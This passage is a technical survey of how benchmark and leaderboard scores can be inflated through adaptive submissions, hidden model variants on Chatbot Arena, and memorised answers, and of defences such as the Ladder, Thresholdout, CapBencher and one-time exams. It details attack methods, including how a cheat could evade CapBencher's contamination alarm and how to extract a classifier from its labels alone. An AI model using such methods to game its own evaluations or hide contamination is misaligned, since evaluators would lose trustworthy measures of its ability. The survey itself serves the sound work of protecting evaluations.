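The proof counts the sequences of scores an entrant could receive. Each score has n + 1 possible values, so k scores can arrive in at most (n + 1)ᵏ different sequences. Once the entrant has settled on a strategy (including any coin flips), each sequence leads to one final submission. The attack is therefore no better than picking the best of (n + 1)ᵏ submissions fixed in advance. Substituting that number for k in the best-of-k formula bounds the gain at √(k ln(n + 1)/(2n)) for yes/no questions. For 500 submissions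 on a 10,000-question test, the bound is 48 percentage points, almost the whole distance from guessing to a perfect score, so it is more useful for showing how the gain grows than for predicting its size.

For m possible answers, the bound on the gain is of order

max{ √(k ln n / (nm)), k ln n / n }.

The first term is larger while k is below about n/m, ignoring logarithms. In that range, an entrant needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to get the same gain as on a yes/no test. Above that range, each submission adds at most about one correct answer, again ignoring logarithms.

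This slowdown is much larger than the extra information in each label would suggest. A label with 1,000 possible values holds only about ten times as many bits as a yes/no label. But random guesses at such labels are almost always wrong, so random submissions get very similar scores. On 10,000 yes/no questions, the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of 50. With 1,000 possible answers per question, a random submission gets about 10 questions right, with a standard deviation of about 3, so its score gives much less information about the answers.

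Their *point-wise attack* generalises the vote. The entrant submits k random sheets and records their accuracies, α₁ to αₖ. For each candidate label on a question, the entrant multiplies one factor per sheet, using αⱼ if sheet j gave that label and (1 − αⱼ)/(m − 1) if it gave another, then picks the label with the largest product. Feldman and colleagues prove that no attack that uses random sheets and decides each question separately can do better on average. They also show that the gain is at least of order √k/(m√n), so increasing k in proportion to m² is enough to keep this lower bound the same.

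The gain shrinks as the number of labels grows because the correct label has to outscore more alternatives. Suppose an entrant makes k = 100 submissions to a test of n = 10,000 questions. The weighted vote for the correct label is then about √(k/n) = 0.1 standard deviations above its chance level, however many labels there are. This raises the chance of picking the correct label from 50% to about 54% on a yes/no question, but only from 10% to about 11.5% on a question with ten labels.

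The theory does not settle how fast the number of submissions needed for a fixed gain grows with m. The upper bound allows it to grow in proportion to m, while the attack is guaranteed to work only if the number grows as m². Feldman and colleagues conjecture that their analysis of the attack is tight. In their simulations with 100,000 questions, the number grew roughly as m to the power 1.2 or 1.3. At that rate, with ten times as many possible answers, the attack would need 16 to 20 times as many submissions.

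They also give a *reconstruction attack*, which uses all its submissions to recover the labels of a small block of questions exactly and guesses the rest. Its gain is of order k·log(k/m)/(n·log m), close to the upper bound when k is large. But it requires access to the questions, and nobody knows how to decode efficiently for more than two classes. Decoding is easy on yes/no tests, where this attack can beat the vote. With 500 submissions to 10,000 questions, Lindström's coin-weighing design would recover about 2,200 labels, for a gain of 11 points. The two methods give the same gain at about 250 submissions.

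Feldman and colleagues then tried the point-wise attack on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. They assumed the attacker already had a standard network that was right on 75.1% of the images. In each case they allowed 5,200 queries and averaged the results of ten simulated attacks.

- Using the network's confidence values as a starting guess about each label, the attack added 0.42 percentage points.
- When they attacked only the 10,000 images on which the network was least confident, it added 1.44 points.
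- When they also restricted the choice on each of those images to the network's two favourite labels, it added 3.0 points.

The last attack did best because it turned a 1,000-class problem into something like a yes/no test on a fifth of the images. But it could not correct an image whose true label was outside the network's top two guesses. The top two included the true label for 85.3% of all images, so the attack could not have gained more than 10.2 points.

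The protection therefore depends on how many questions the entrant is still unsure about and how many answers seem plausible for each, rather than on how many answers the test allows. A mathematics exam may accept any whole number, but for an entrant whose model has narrowed most of the hard problems to two candidate answers each, it is closer to a short yes/no test. However, Feldman and colleagues point out that attacks that exploit this require more sophistication, so a well-intentioned researcher is less likely to carry one out by accident.

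### What no efficient scoring rule can guarantee

These attacks exploit a server that reports accuracy on the test set. Hardt and Ullman (2014) asked in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* whether any other way of answering queries could stay accurate no matter how people choose them.

In their model, a mechanism holds n samples from a population and has no other information about it. An analyst repeatedly asks what share of the population has some yes/no property, and the mechanism has to answer to within a small constant error. It may add noise, round its answers or do any other calculation. For a benchmark, the samples are the test questions, and the property is whether a submitted model answers a question correctly.

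If the analyst fixes the queries in advance, the average over a sample of n points stays accurate for a number of queries almost exponential in n. For adaptive queries, which can depend on earlier answers, Hardt and Ullman proved that no efficient mechanism can stay accurate beyond roughly n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to order n². It cannot be much lower, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient mechanism that handles nearly n² adaptive queries.

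In both proofs, an analyst works out which data points are in the mechanism's sample. The method uses a *fingerprinting code*, a tool from anti-piracy research. A film distributor gives each customer a copy with a different pattern of invisible marks. Even if several customers mix their copies to disguise the source, the marks in the pirated version identify at least one of them. In the proofs, the possible data points correspond to the customers, and the points in the mechanism's sample correspond to the customers who mix their copies. Each query assigns marks to the points, and the mechanism's answers gradually reveal which points it is using. The analyst encrypts the queries so that the mechanism can read the marks only on the points in its sample.

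Hardt and Ullman's analyst identifies one sample with about n² queries, leaves it out of later queries, and repeats the process, using about n³ queries in all. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that identifies samples as it goes, so on the order of n² queries are enough for the whole set. The analyst can then ask a question on which those samples misrepresent the population.

The results depend on several assumptions:

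- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography relies on them.
- The mechanism is efficient, meaning that it answers each query in time polynomial in n and in the number of bits describing a data point.
- That number of bits grows faster than log n. Otherwise a large sample could cover the whole range of possible data points, and its averages would be accurate for every query. (For data only slightly above this threshold, the proofs need a stronger assumption, that some one-way functions are exponentially hard to reverse.)
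- The analyst knows the population, though not which samples the mechanism holds.

If each data point has on the order of n² bits, Steinke and Ullman's limit holds without assumptions about cryptography or efficiency, so it applies even to a mechanism with unlimited computing power.

Most leaderboards are far from this limit. Ignoring constants, n² is 100 million queries for a test of 10,000 questions, but only 10,000 for a test of 100. A leaderboard that reports plain accuracy fails much sooner, because the majority vote already produces a large error when k is a modest fraction of n. The theorems cover only mechanisms that must answer every query accurately, so they don't apply to Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a leaderboard rule that reports a new score only after a clear improvement.

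### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote, has no answer key. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. Nobody can look up the prompts in advance because visitors haven't written them yet, but a company can still submit several models and publish the best result.

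Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were doing this. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the unpublished models, they also collected random match-ups from January to March 2025 and worked out who had made the anonymous entrants. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate image leaderboard.

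The Arena did not require providers to publish every result or guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they disclose that the study began after they noticed one of these models appearing in fewer match-ups than commercial rivals. They raised this with the operators in November 2024. The following month the operators published a policy committing them to a consistent sampling rate, but Singh and colleagues report that they still saw disparities.

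They also tested the effect of selection on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference could only have been luck, and was well within the margins of error of about 20 points each way. They then submitted two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These margins of error also overlap, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap was luck.

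The paper's estimates for larger numbers of variants come from simulation, and they conflict. In one passage, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in another, testing twenty raises it by about 50.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a better estimate of the part due to luck. He resampled 4,676 Arena votes, with a median of 163 per model, and calculated an expected gain of 45 points from publishing the best of 27 scores that differed only by chance. Because the noise in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, he projects a gain of only 10 points at 3,464 votes, the median for a newly launched model on the live site.

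Luck alone would therefore have given Meta a modest advantage if its variants received that many votes, and a much larger one if they received only a few hundred. A larger gain at high vote counts would have to come from real differences between the variants. Singh and colleagues include such differences in their model, in which a provider whose models are weaker on average can overtake a stronger rival that submits only once. Voters may prefer the winning variant, so this part of the gain should remain when new votes are collected, though it is still unfair to a rival that had only one attempt.

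Selection would raise scores more if a language model replaced the human voters. With a single judge model and a single prompt, Messing projects a gain of 41 points from 27 variants at the higher vote count, because extra match-ups do not average out the judge's quirks. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces the projected gain to 7 points.

Private testing also gives companies data they can use for training, because every variant on the site receives prompts from visitors. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget, varying the share of Arena data from none to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Unlike a lucky score, this kind of improvement should carry over to new Arena prompts, but it misleads people who treat the Arena score as a measure of general ability.

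### How many hidden attempts a lead can survive

Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore start from a published lead over a particular rival and calculate how many hidden variants the company could have tested before the lead stopped being good evidence that any of its variants was better.

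How much selection helps depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. Each variant's lead over the rival includes some luck shared by the whole family and some of its own, and selection can exploit only the variant's own luck. If all the variants were identical and scored on the same test, picking the best would gain nothing. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants raise the required lead by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Since outsiders can't observe the correlation, the method produces a curve showing the largest acceptable number of variants for each assumed minimum correlation.

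That correlation is hard to measure on related public models because the result can change considerably with how the scores are averaged and what is treated as the random sample. Yang and Chen fine-tuned several versions of one small model and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The correlation between versions was 0.90 across all the questions together, but only 0.46 when the two benchmarks were weighted equally, as on the leaderboard they were studying. GSM8K has 1,319 questions against MMLU's 14,042, so its average is noisier and accounted for 91% of the variance. The versions also agreed much less on GSM8K questions. When Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92.

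They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. The median of 394 leads over the next-ranked model from a different provider was 0.17 standard errors, short of the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level. Only three leads reached that threshold, even without a correction for hidden attempts.

Allowing for 27 attempts, with no assumption about their correlation, raises the required lead to about 2.9 standard errors. Only one of the three leads is that large. The top-ranked model's lead, at 2.61 standard errors, could survive about 13 to 17 hidden variants under the correlations Yang and Chen treat as plausible. It would survive 27 only if every pair of variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors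 survived 27 attempts under every correction in their main analysis.

Ordinary sampling error could explain the order of most neighbouring models on this leaderboard, even without hidden selection. The scores are so close that a little luck can move a model past several rivals, which also makes selection more useful to a company that wants a higher rank.

The audit does not show that anyone on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested hidden variants. Yang and Chen had no private records from the companies, and they took the figure of 27 from Chatbot Arena. Their guarantee holds only if the company fixes its set of variants before it sees any benchmark results. If it builds new variants in response to earlier scores, as in the final step of the boosting attack, the curve no longer applies. They suggest that operators ask for a record of how and when each company chose its candidates, or score the chosen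 model again on independent data.

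## Leaderboards that report less

All of these attacks depend on the server's replies, so an operator can make the replies rarer, coarser or noisier. Kaggle rounds scores, limits how often each team can submit, and bases the final ranking on questions that never counted towards the public leaderboard.

### Rounding and submission caps

Rounding scores gives little protection unless it is very coarse. On a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, the accuracy of a random answer sheet has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the server rounds to whole points, about 68% of random sheets come back as 50%, and the entrant can discard them. The other 32% come back as 49% or lower, or 51% or higher, and these help a majority vote most. An entrant who combines only these sheets from 500 submissions would still gain about 7.7 points, compared with 8.9 for the best vote using exact scores.

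Rounding to the nearest 5 points would stop an entrant who submits only random sheets, because practically all of them would score 50%. But an entrant who already knows 500 of the answers could include them in every sheet. That would raise the average accuracy to 52.5%, where the rounded score switches from 50% to 55%. Each reply would then show again whether the random part did better or worse than average, which is enough for the simple vote. Rounding would also hurt honest entrants, since a model with 83% accuracy would get the same score as one with 87%.

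Caps on submissions are more effective, and Blum and Hardt describe them as Kaggle's main protection for its public scores. But a cap has to be tight, because the gain from the simple vote grows with the square root of the number of submissions. On a test of 10,000 yes/no questions, limiting that gain to 1 point means allowing each entrant only about 10 submissions in total. Limiting it to 3 points means allowing about 90, which an entrant making five a day would use up in 18 days.

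The operator can safely allow more submissions when each question has many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues left open how many more, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) settled the question with attacks that match their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. When the number of submissions is small, the safe cap grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible answers, at least against entrants who start with no knowledge of the labels.

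Submission caps also work only if the organizers can tell entrants apart. Someone with ten accounts can make ten times as many submissions, which multiplies the gain from the vote by about 3.2. Contest rules usually forbid multiple accounts, but ten separate teams can get the same effect by sharing their scores.

A stricter operator could grade each submission on questions that no earlier submission was graded on. Entrants would then gain nothing by adapting to earlier scores, but 100 submissions to a 10,000-question test would get only 100 questions each, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 5 points. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives this method an error of order √(k log k / n) for k submissions and n questions. That is no better than the worst case for raw scores on the whole test, √(k/n), and the error affects honest entrants too.

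### A final score on fresh questions

Kaggle accepts that entrants may overfit the public leaderboard. It divides the hidden test set in two, computes public scores on one part, and ranks the teams on the other after the contest closes. In its Photo Quality Prediction contest, Kaggle used 3,600 of the 12,000 test items for the public scores and the other 8,400 for the final ones. The 200 teams made 1,830 submissions.

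Splitting the test makes the public scores easier to inflate. On yes/no questions graded by accuracy, a simple vote over 500 random submissions would raise the public score by about 12 points if it covered 3,600 questions, and by 6.5 if it covered all 12,000. The vote would not change the final score, which uses the other 8,400 questions. Nobody sees a score on those questions before the deadline, so the bound for submissions fixed in advance applies to them. With 95% confidence, all 1,830 submissions would have final accuracies within 2.6 points of their true values.

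This protection ends when the operator publishes the final scores, because teams can then adapt to the private questions too. That suits a contest with a deadline better than a benchmark that companies use for years. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, keeps the split permanently. Researchers can request access to most of its questions, but to appear on the leaderboard they must submit their model for testing on a private subset. This can expose a model that has memorised the released questions, though each new score also reveals a little about the private ones.

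### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep a running leaderboard accurate without limiting submissions. The operator chooses a step size η in advance. The server works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. Start with no score on display.
2. For each submission, compute its error rate on the hidden test set.
3. If this is lower than the displayed rate by more than η, display it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
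4. Otherwise, leave the displayed rate unchanged.

Suppose the step is 1 percentage point and the displayed error is 20%. A submission with an error of 19.4% doesn't change the display. One with an error of 18.7% changes it to 19%, and the next submission to change it must have an error below 18%.

The displayed error falls by at least η whenever it changes, so it can change only about 1/η times. An entrant learns only when it changed and to what value. Blum and Hardt show that t submissions can produce at most (4t/η)^(1/η + 2) different histories of displayed errors. For 500 submissions and an η of 5 percentage points, this is about 10¹⁰¹, whereas exact scores on 10,000 questions allow about 10²⁰⁰⁰. By the counting argument from the previous section, having fewer possible histories limits the entrant's gain more tightly, which leads to the error bound.

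Let Rₜ be the displayed error after t submissions, and let R*ₜ be the lowest true error among them, meaning the error on the whole population from which the operator drew the n questions. Then for every ε > 0,

P(|R*ₜ − Rₜ| > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1).

With a suitable step, the displayed error stays within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true error throughout k submissions, with high probability.

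For 500 submissions to a 10,000-question test, the best choice of η guarantees an error of at most about 16 points with 95% confidence. This guarantee is weak, since the simple vote gains only 7.1 points even against exact scores. But the guaranteed limit rises only to about 19 points for a million submissions, while exact scores would reveal the whole answer key after far fewer. Halving the limit takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times in ordinary sampling.

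The bound covers only the best true error so far. A team that submits a model slightly worse than its best learns only that the model did not beat the displayed score by the required step. This narrower goal lets the Ladder avoid the n² limit described earlier. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below order √(log k / n), even if entrants never adapt.

If the operator runs a separate Ladder for each team, the guarantee again assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if someone has M accounts, keeping the error within ε takes about M/ε³ test questions, up to logarithmic factors. Ten accounts therefore require a test ten times as long. Blum and Hardt suggest a more conservative design that works even if entrants have many accounts. It uses one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, and every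 submission has to pass through them starting from the top rank.

Since η is hard to choose in advance, they also give a version that sets the step automatically. It compares a new submission with the previous best question by question, and requires an improvement of at least s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. This is equivalent to a significance test at roughly the 15% level, although they call it a heuristic because the test assumes that entrants do not adapt.

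In a simulated vote attack on the self-adjusting Ladder, the leaderboard's error was no larger than chance alone would produce for the best of k random answer sheets. Each time a random sheet sets a new record, the next record becomes harder to reach, so the attacker soon stops receiving new scores.

They also replayed the photo contest's submissions through this version. In the final top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped, a difference well within sampling error. Teams had hardly overfitted in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already accurate, but gives little evidence of how much damage it would prevent.

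### Adding noise to the Ladder

An entrant who knows some of the answers can extract more information from the Ladder. They first give wrong answers to all the questions they know, then correct a batch of them in each later submission. Every submission beats the last by enough to get a new score, even though it answers the other questions at random. The entrant subtracts the contribution of the known answers from each score and uses the remainder in the usual vote.

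*Climbing a shaky ladder* uses this trick to prove a limit. An entrant can get about 1/α informative scores from a leaderboard that is accurate to within α. A vote based on these scores creates an error of about √(1/(αn)), which is smaller than α only if α is larger than n^(−1/3). So a leaderboard whose new scores stay close to the raw ones cannot improve on the Ladder's n^(−1/3).

"Close" here means within 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point on 10,000 questions. The self-adjusting Ladder fits this definition because it rounds to the nearest multiple of 1/n. Hardt says the basic Ladder does too, but its rounding error can be as large as η/2, so it seems to fit only if η is at most 1/√n.

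His solution, the Shaky Ladder, reports scores that are not close to the raw ones. It adds random noise to each comparison and to each new score it displays, which reduces the error to order n^(−2/5), again with logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates for 10,000 questions are 4.6 points for the Ladder and 2.5 for the Shaky Ladder, compared with 1 point for ordinary sampling error.

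The proof relies on *differential privacy*, a property that statisticians use to protect personal records. A procedure has this property if changing any single record barely changes the probability of any output. Here the records are the test questions with their answers. Whatever an entrant builds from the displayed scores can then hardly depend on any particular question, so it can't be closely fitted to the test. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) first proved that differential privacy limits this kind of fitting. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and Smith, 2015) strengthened the result, and without the stronger version Hardt's proof would give no improvement over the Ladder.

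In simulations, he found that noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the vote attack. His code measures scores from −1 to 1, so on 10,000 questions this is 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, or three times the natural spread of scores from random answer sheets. This cuts the attacker's gain by a factor of √(1 + 3²) ≈ 3.2, from 7.1 points to 2.3 for 500 submissions. The attacker can get back to 7.1 points with ten times as many submissions, so noise only delays the attack unless there is a cap on submissions.

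This noise also harms honest entrants. If two models differ by 1 point on the test and each score gets its own noise, the worse model gets the higher score about 32% of the time.

### The reusable holdout

In ordinary data analysis, researchers usually have training data of their own and use a hidden *holdout* set to check whether their findings are real. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, exploit this in an algorithm called Thresholdout. An analyst's query might be "what share of cases does this model classify correctly?" The server has both data sets, a threshold T such as 4 points, and a budget B. For each query, it does the following:

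1. Compute the answer on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If they differ by no more than T plus some noise, return the training answer.
3. Otherwise, return the holdout answer plus noise, and reduce the budget by one.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The analyst could have calculated the training answer themselves, so in the second step they learn only that it roughly agrees with the holdout answer. The server adds noise to the threshold, to each comparison, and to each holdout answer it releases. It redraws the threshold noise after each deduction from the budget. Without noise in the comparison, an analyst could find the exact point at which the reply changes and use it to work out the holdout answer.

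The noise raises the number of safe queries from about n to about n². With raw answers, the worst-case error after k adaptive queries is about √(k/n), so an operator who can tolerate an error of τ can answer about τ²n queries. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out that this is no better than using fresh data for every query. With noise, the information the analyst gains about any one record grows in proportion to √k instead of k. The error is then about k^(1/4)/√n, and the operator can answer about τ⁴n² queries.

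For 10,000 holdout records and a tolerance of 10 points, the number of queries rises from about 100 to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At a tolerance of 1 point, both formulas give a single query, so noise helps only an operator who can accept errors well above 1/√n.

Thresholdout goes further by counting only the queries on which the training answer is misleading against its budget. The total number of queries can be exponential in n, provided that somewhat fewer than n² are misleading. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticises this limit. The limit matters most if an analyst is hostile, since an attacker can produce misleading queries at will and exhaust the budget for everyone. Giving each analyst a separate budget would bring back the problem of multiple accounts.

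The proven guarantees also require a lot of data. With the constants in the theorem by Dwork and colleagues, a holdout set needs about 17 million records to answer 1,000 queries to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. They say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and they chose less cautious ones for their experiments.

The first experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label, so no model could do better than 50%. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, this classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold.

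In the second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, enough for a classifier to reach about 61% accuracy. Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier, so it had not hidden all the useful information.

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) offers a more practical guarantee. One method guesses each answer, and a second step checks the guess against holdout data and attaches a margin of error. In a test with 40,000 queries, four guesses failed the check, and the stated margin was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error.

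Thresholdout could also work for benchmarks that publish some of their questions. Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem allows any source of provisional answers, so a server could use a model's score on the public questions in place of the training answer. It would then reveal the hidden score only when the public score is misleading, perhaps because the model had memorised the public questions.

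They give a similar method for yes/no replies that limits how often the server can give one of the two answers. The pass/fail attack described earlier recovers 1,000 yes/no answers in 1,009 submissions, hundreds of which pass. If the server stopped replying after ten passes, a record of 1,000 verdicts could reveal at most 78 bits, about 8% of the answer key. But an honest team with a good model would use up ten passes just as quickly.

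### Publishing answers with a known ceiling

*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026), a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes publishing the questions together with answers that nobody can fully predict. A mathematics problem might ask for a number that is either 1 more or 1 less than the solution, so that both answers are logically correct. The benchmark's creator picks one at random for each problem and publishes only that one. A model that solves every problem still has to guess which answer the creator picked, so its expected score is 50%. With L equally likely answers, the highest expected score is 1/L.

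A score well above the ceiling suggests that the model has seen the published answers. Ishida and colleagues use a one-sided exact binomial test, which gives the probability that a model that solves every question would score that high by luck. On a benchmark the size of GSM8K (1,319 questions), with a 50% ceiling and a 5% significance level, the test flags any model with at least 690 correct answers, or 52.3%. If hundreds of near-perfect models took the benchmark, a few would reach that score by chance, so the operator would need a stricter significance level.

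They checked the test by training Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on the published answers. The models' scores rose above the ceiling and stayed there, and larger models exceeded it after fewer passes through the data. Training on English versions of the questions also raised scores in some other languages, and the test detected some of these cases.

Another experiment treated the test as a private leaderboard. An automated search repeatedly combined the weights of three existing models, using only each combination's total score on a modified version of GSM8K. A model that has not been fitted to this version's answers cannot expect to score above 50%. The original models scored between 39.9% and 41.0%, but the search found a combination that scored 56.5%. Ordinary optimisation software can therefore overfit a hidden test from scores alone, even if nobody designs an attack on the answer key.

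The alarm is much less sensitive to cheating by weak models. A model that can solve 40% of GSM8K should score about 20% on the randomised version. If it also memorised the published answers to 40% of the questions, its score would rise to about 52%, just below the alarm's threshold, assuming that its wrong answers never match the published ones. For such cases, Ishida and colleagues suggest an extra check by a trusted evaluator who uses the original answers.

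Deliberate cheats can avoid the alarm however much they have memorised. If they give the published answer to half of the questions and a wrong answer to the rest, they get the same score as a perfect model. The organiser could catch this by grading the model on the original answers, but only if those answers are still secret.

Randomising also makes scores less precise. The standard deviation of an accuracy estimate rises from about 1.1 to 2.7 points on GSM8K, and from 0.3 to 1.2 points on MMLU. This has the same effect as cutting GSM8K to a sixth of its length and MMLU to a sixteenth.

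### Answers that people can check but not read

Benchmark authors can also publish each question with a *hash* of its answer. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. Anyone can hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash. The authors usually hash the question together with the answer, so that attackers can't use one precomputed table of hashes for every question.

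This protects only answers that are hard to guess. An attacker can hash every plausible answer on their own computer, where no server counts the attempts. A yes/no question takes at most two hashes. Some hash functions are deliberately slow, but even at one minute per hash, one processor core can try every whole number from 0 to 999 in under 17 hours. The 456,976 four-letter passwords from the earlier example would take one core 317 days, or a thousand cores less than 8 hours. A language model can shorten the search by suggesting likely answers first. If it gets a question right once in a hundred attempts, about a hundred hashes should be enough.

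Hashing each answer separately also lets the attacker check every answer, which reveals more than a leaderboard with exact scores does. The benchmark's creators could instead hash the whole answer sheet as one text. A test of 100 yes/no questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer sheets, far too many to try, but the hash could then confirm only a perfect score. Hashing therefore works best for questions with precise, obscure answers, such as the name of an unusual chemical.

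*QuArch* stores its answers in encrypted files, which its grading program decrypts only in memory. This should prevent web crawlers from accidentally adding the answers to training data, but a determined person running the program could presumably still extract them.

### Exams that happen once

The remaining option is to keep a test secret only until everyone has taken it. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Organisers announce the rules, input format and computing limits in advance, but keep even the types of task secret. Entrants submit a final version of their model before anyone outside the task committee sees a problem. The organisers run all the models with the same software, then publish the tasks, grading code and results.

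Before the event, the organisers also publish a hash of the encrypted task archive to commit themselves to its contents. If they changed a task after seeing the results, the archive would no longer match the hash. An attacker couldn't guess the hashed contents piece by piece, because the archive is a single large file.

Because each entrant submits once, nobody can adapt to earlier scores, and the simple bound for fixed submissions applies. With 200 entrants and 1,000 questions, all the scores would be within 6.7 points of their true values with 95% confidence. This margin is too wide to separate close rivals, and Cruz and Aji acknowledge that a small set of tasks might favour some models by chance. A company can still build many variants beforehand, but it has to choose one without seeing their test scores.

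The format works best when the organisers have the model's weights and run it themselves. If a company provides only online access to its model, it can promise not to change the model during the event, but the organisers can't verify this. Cruz and Aji therefore propose reporting such results separately, as less certain. Their paper is a position paper, and they have not yet held a trial event.

Every new event also needs new problems, which are expensive if experts have to write them. ArxivRoll, a system described in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2026), automates this step by generating a new private test from recent scientific articles every six months and using it for a single round of evaluation. This design was inspired by the one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable as long as nobody reuses the key. ArxivRoll's exercises include restoring the order of a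 text and filling in missing parts, so they are easy to replace but cover much less than an exam written by experts.

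## Locating a model's decision boundary from labels alone

Even if a classifier returns only labels, a customer can locate points on its *decision boundary*, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Suppose a photo service labels one picture "dog" and another "cat". An attacker can find a point between them where the label changes by *bisection*, the same binary search as in the pass/fail attack on benchmarks. Each query is a half-and-half blend of the two current pictures. If the service labels the blend "dog", it replaces the dog picture; otherwise it replaces the other one.

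Pictures can vary almost continuously, unlike answer sheets, so the search can keep halving the gap between the two inputs until it is tiny. If the inputs start a distance D apart, log₂(D/ε) queries locate a boundary point to within ε. Twenty queries shrink the gap by a factor of about a million.

### Recovering a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier picks its label by the sign of w·x + b, so its boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. With d input features, there are d + 1 unknowns: the d weights and b. Each boundary point gives one equation, and d independent equations determine w and b up to a scale factor. The attacker doesn't need the size of that factor because it doesn't affect any label, and one known label determines its sign.

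With two features, for example, the boundary points (3, 0) and (0, 2) give 3w₁ + b = 0 and 2w₂ + b = 0. The solutions are the multiples of (w₁, w₂, b) = (2, 3, −6). If the model labels (0, 0) negative, the multiple must be positive.

Greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for handwritten digits, have d = 784. Locating 784 boundary points with 20 bisection steps each takes 15,680 queries. The attacker also needs 784 pairs of differently labelled pictures, but can make them all from one pair by keeping the first picture fixed and changing a different pixel of the second each time. Checking that each changed picture keeps its label takes one query, which brings the total to about 16,500.

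If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two pictures are more than 28 apart, so 20 steps put each point within 0.00003 of the boundary. These errors tilt the copy's boundary more when the points lie close together, so widely spaced starting pairs work better.

If the model also returned confidence values, 785 queries would be enough. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, turns w·x + b into a probability p, and ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers w·x + b, so each query would give a complete equation. With labels alone, each equation takes 20 bisection steps, which makes the attack about 20 times longer.

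Label-only access hides the scale, which determines how quickly the probability rises with distance from the boundary. An attacker therefore can't tell whether the model gave its label for a particular picture a probability of 60% or 99%. But they can still rank pictures by confidence, because in a two-class linear model confidence always increases with distance from the boundary.

### From spam filters to paid predictions

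In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied this kind of attack on spam filters. Their method starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, then changes the first message's features one at a time to match the second's until the label changes. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. Since the scale of the weights is arbitrary, they set the size of this weight to 1.

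Next they use bisection to find a message that is only just acceptable, then move the same feature by one unit to put the message's score about 1 below the threshold. They can then measure the weight of every other feature by changing that feature until the filter blocks the message. A change of 0.25 means the weight is 4, and a change of 10 means it is 0.1. They find the change needed by increasing it exponentially until the label switches, then bisecting.

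The method fails when features can only be present or absent, because the attacker can't change them gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is then NP-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. For example, if a feature has a weight of 0.5, while the threshold and all other weights are whole numbers, the feature matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination is known to be hard. A pass/fail benchmark is also a linear classifier with two-valued inputs, but its hidden weights are all the same size, so the attack on its answer key avoids this difficulty.

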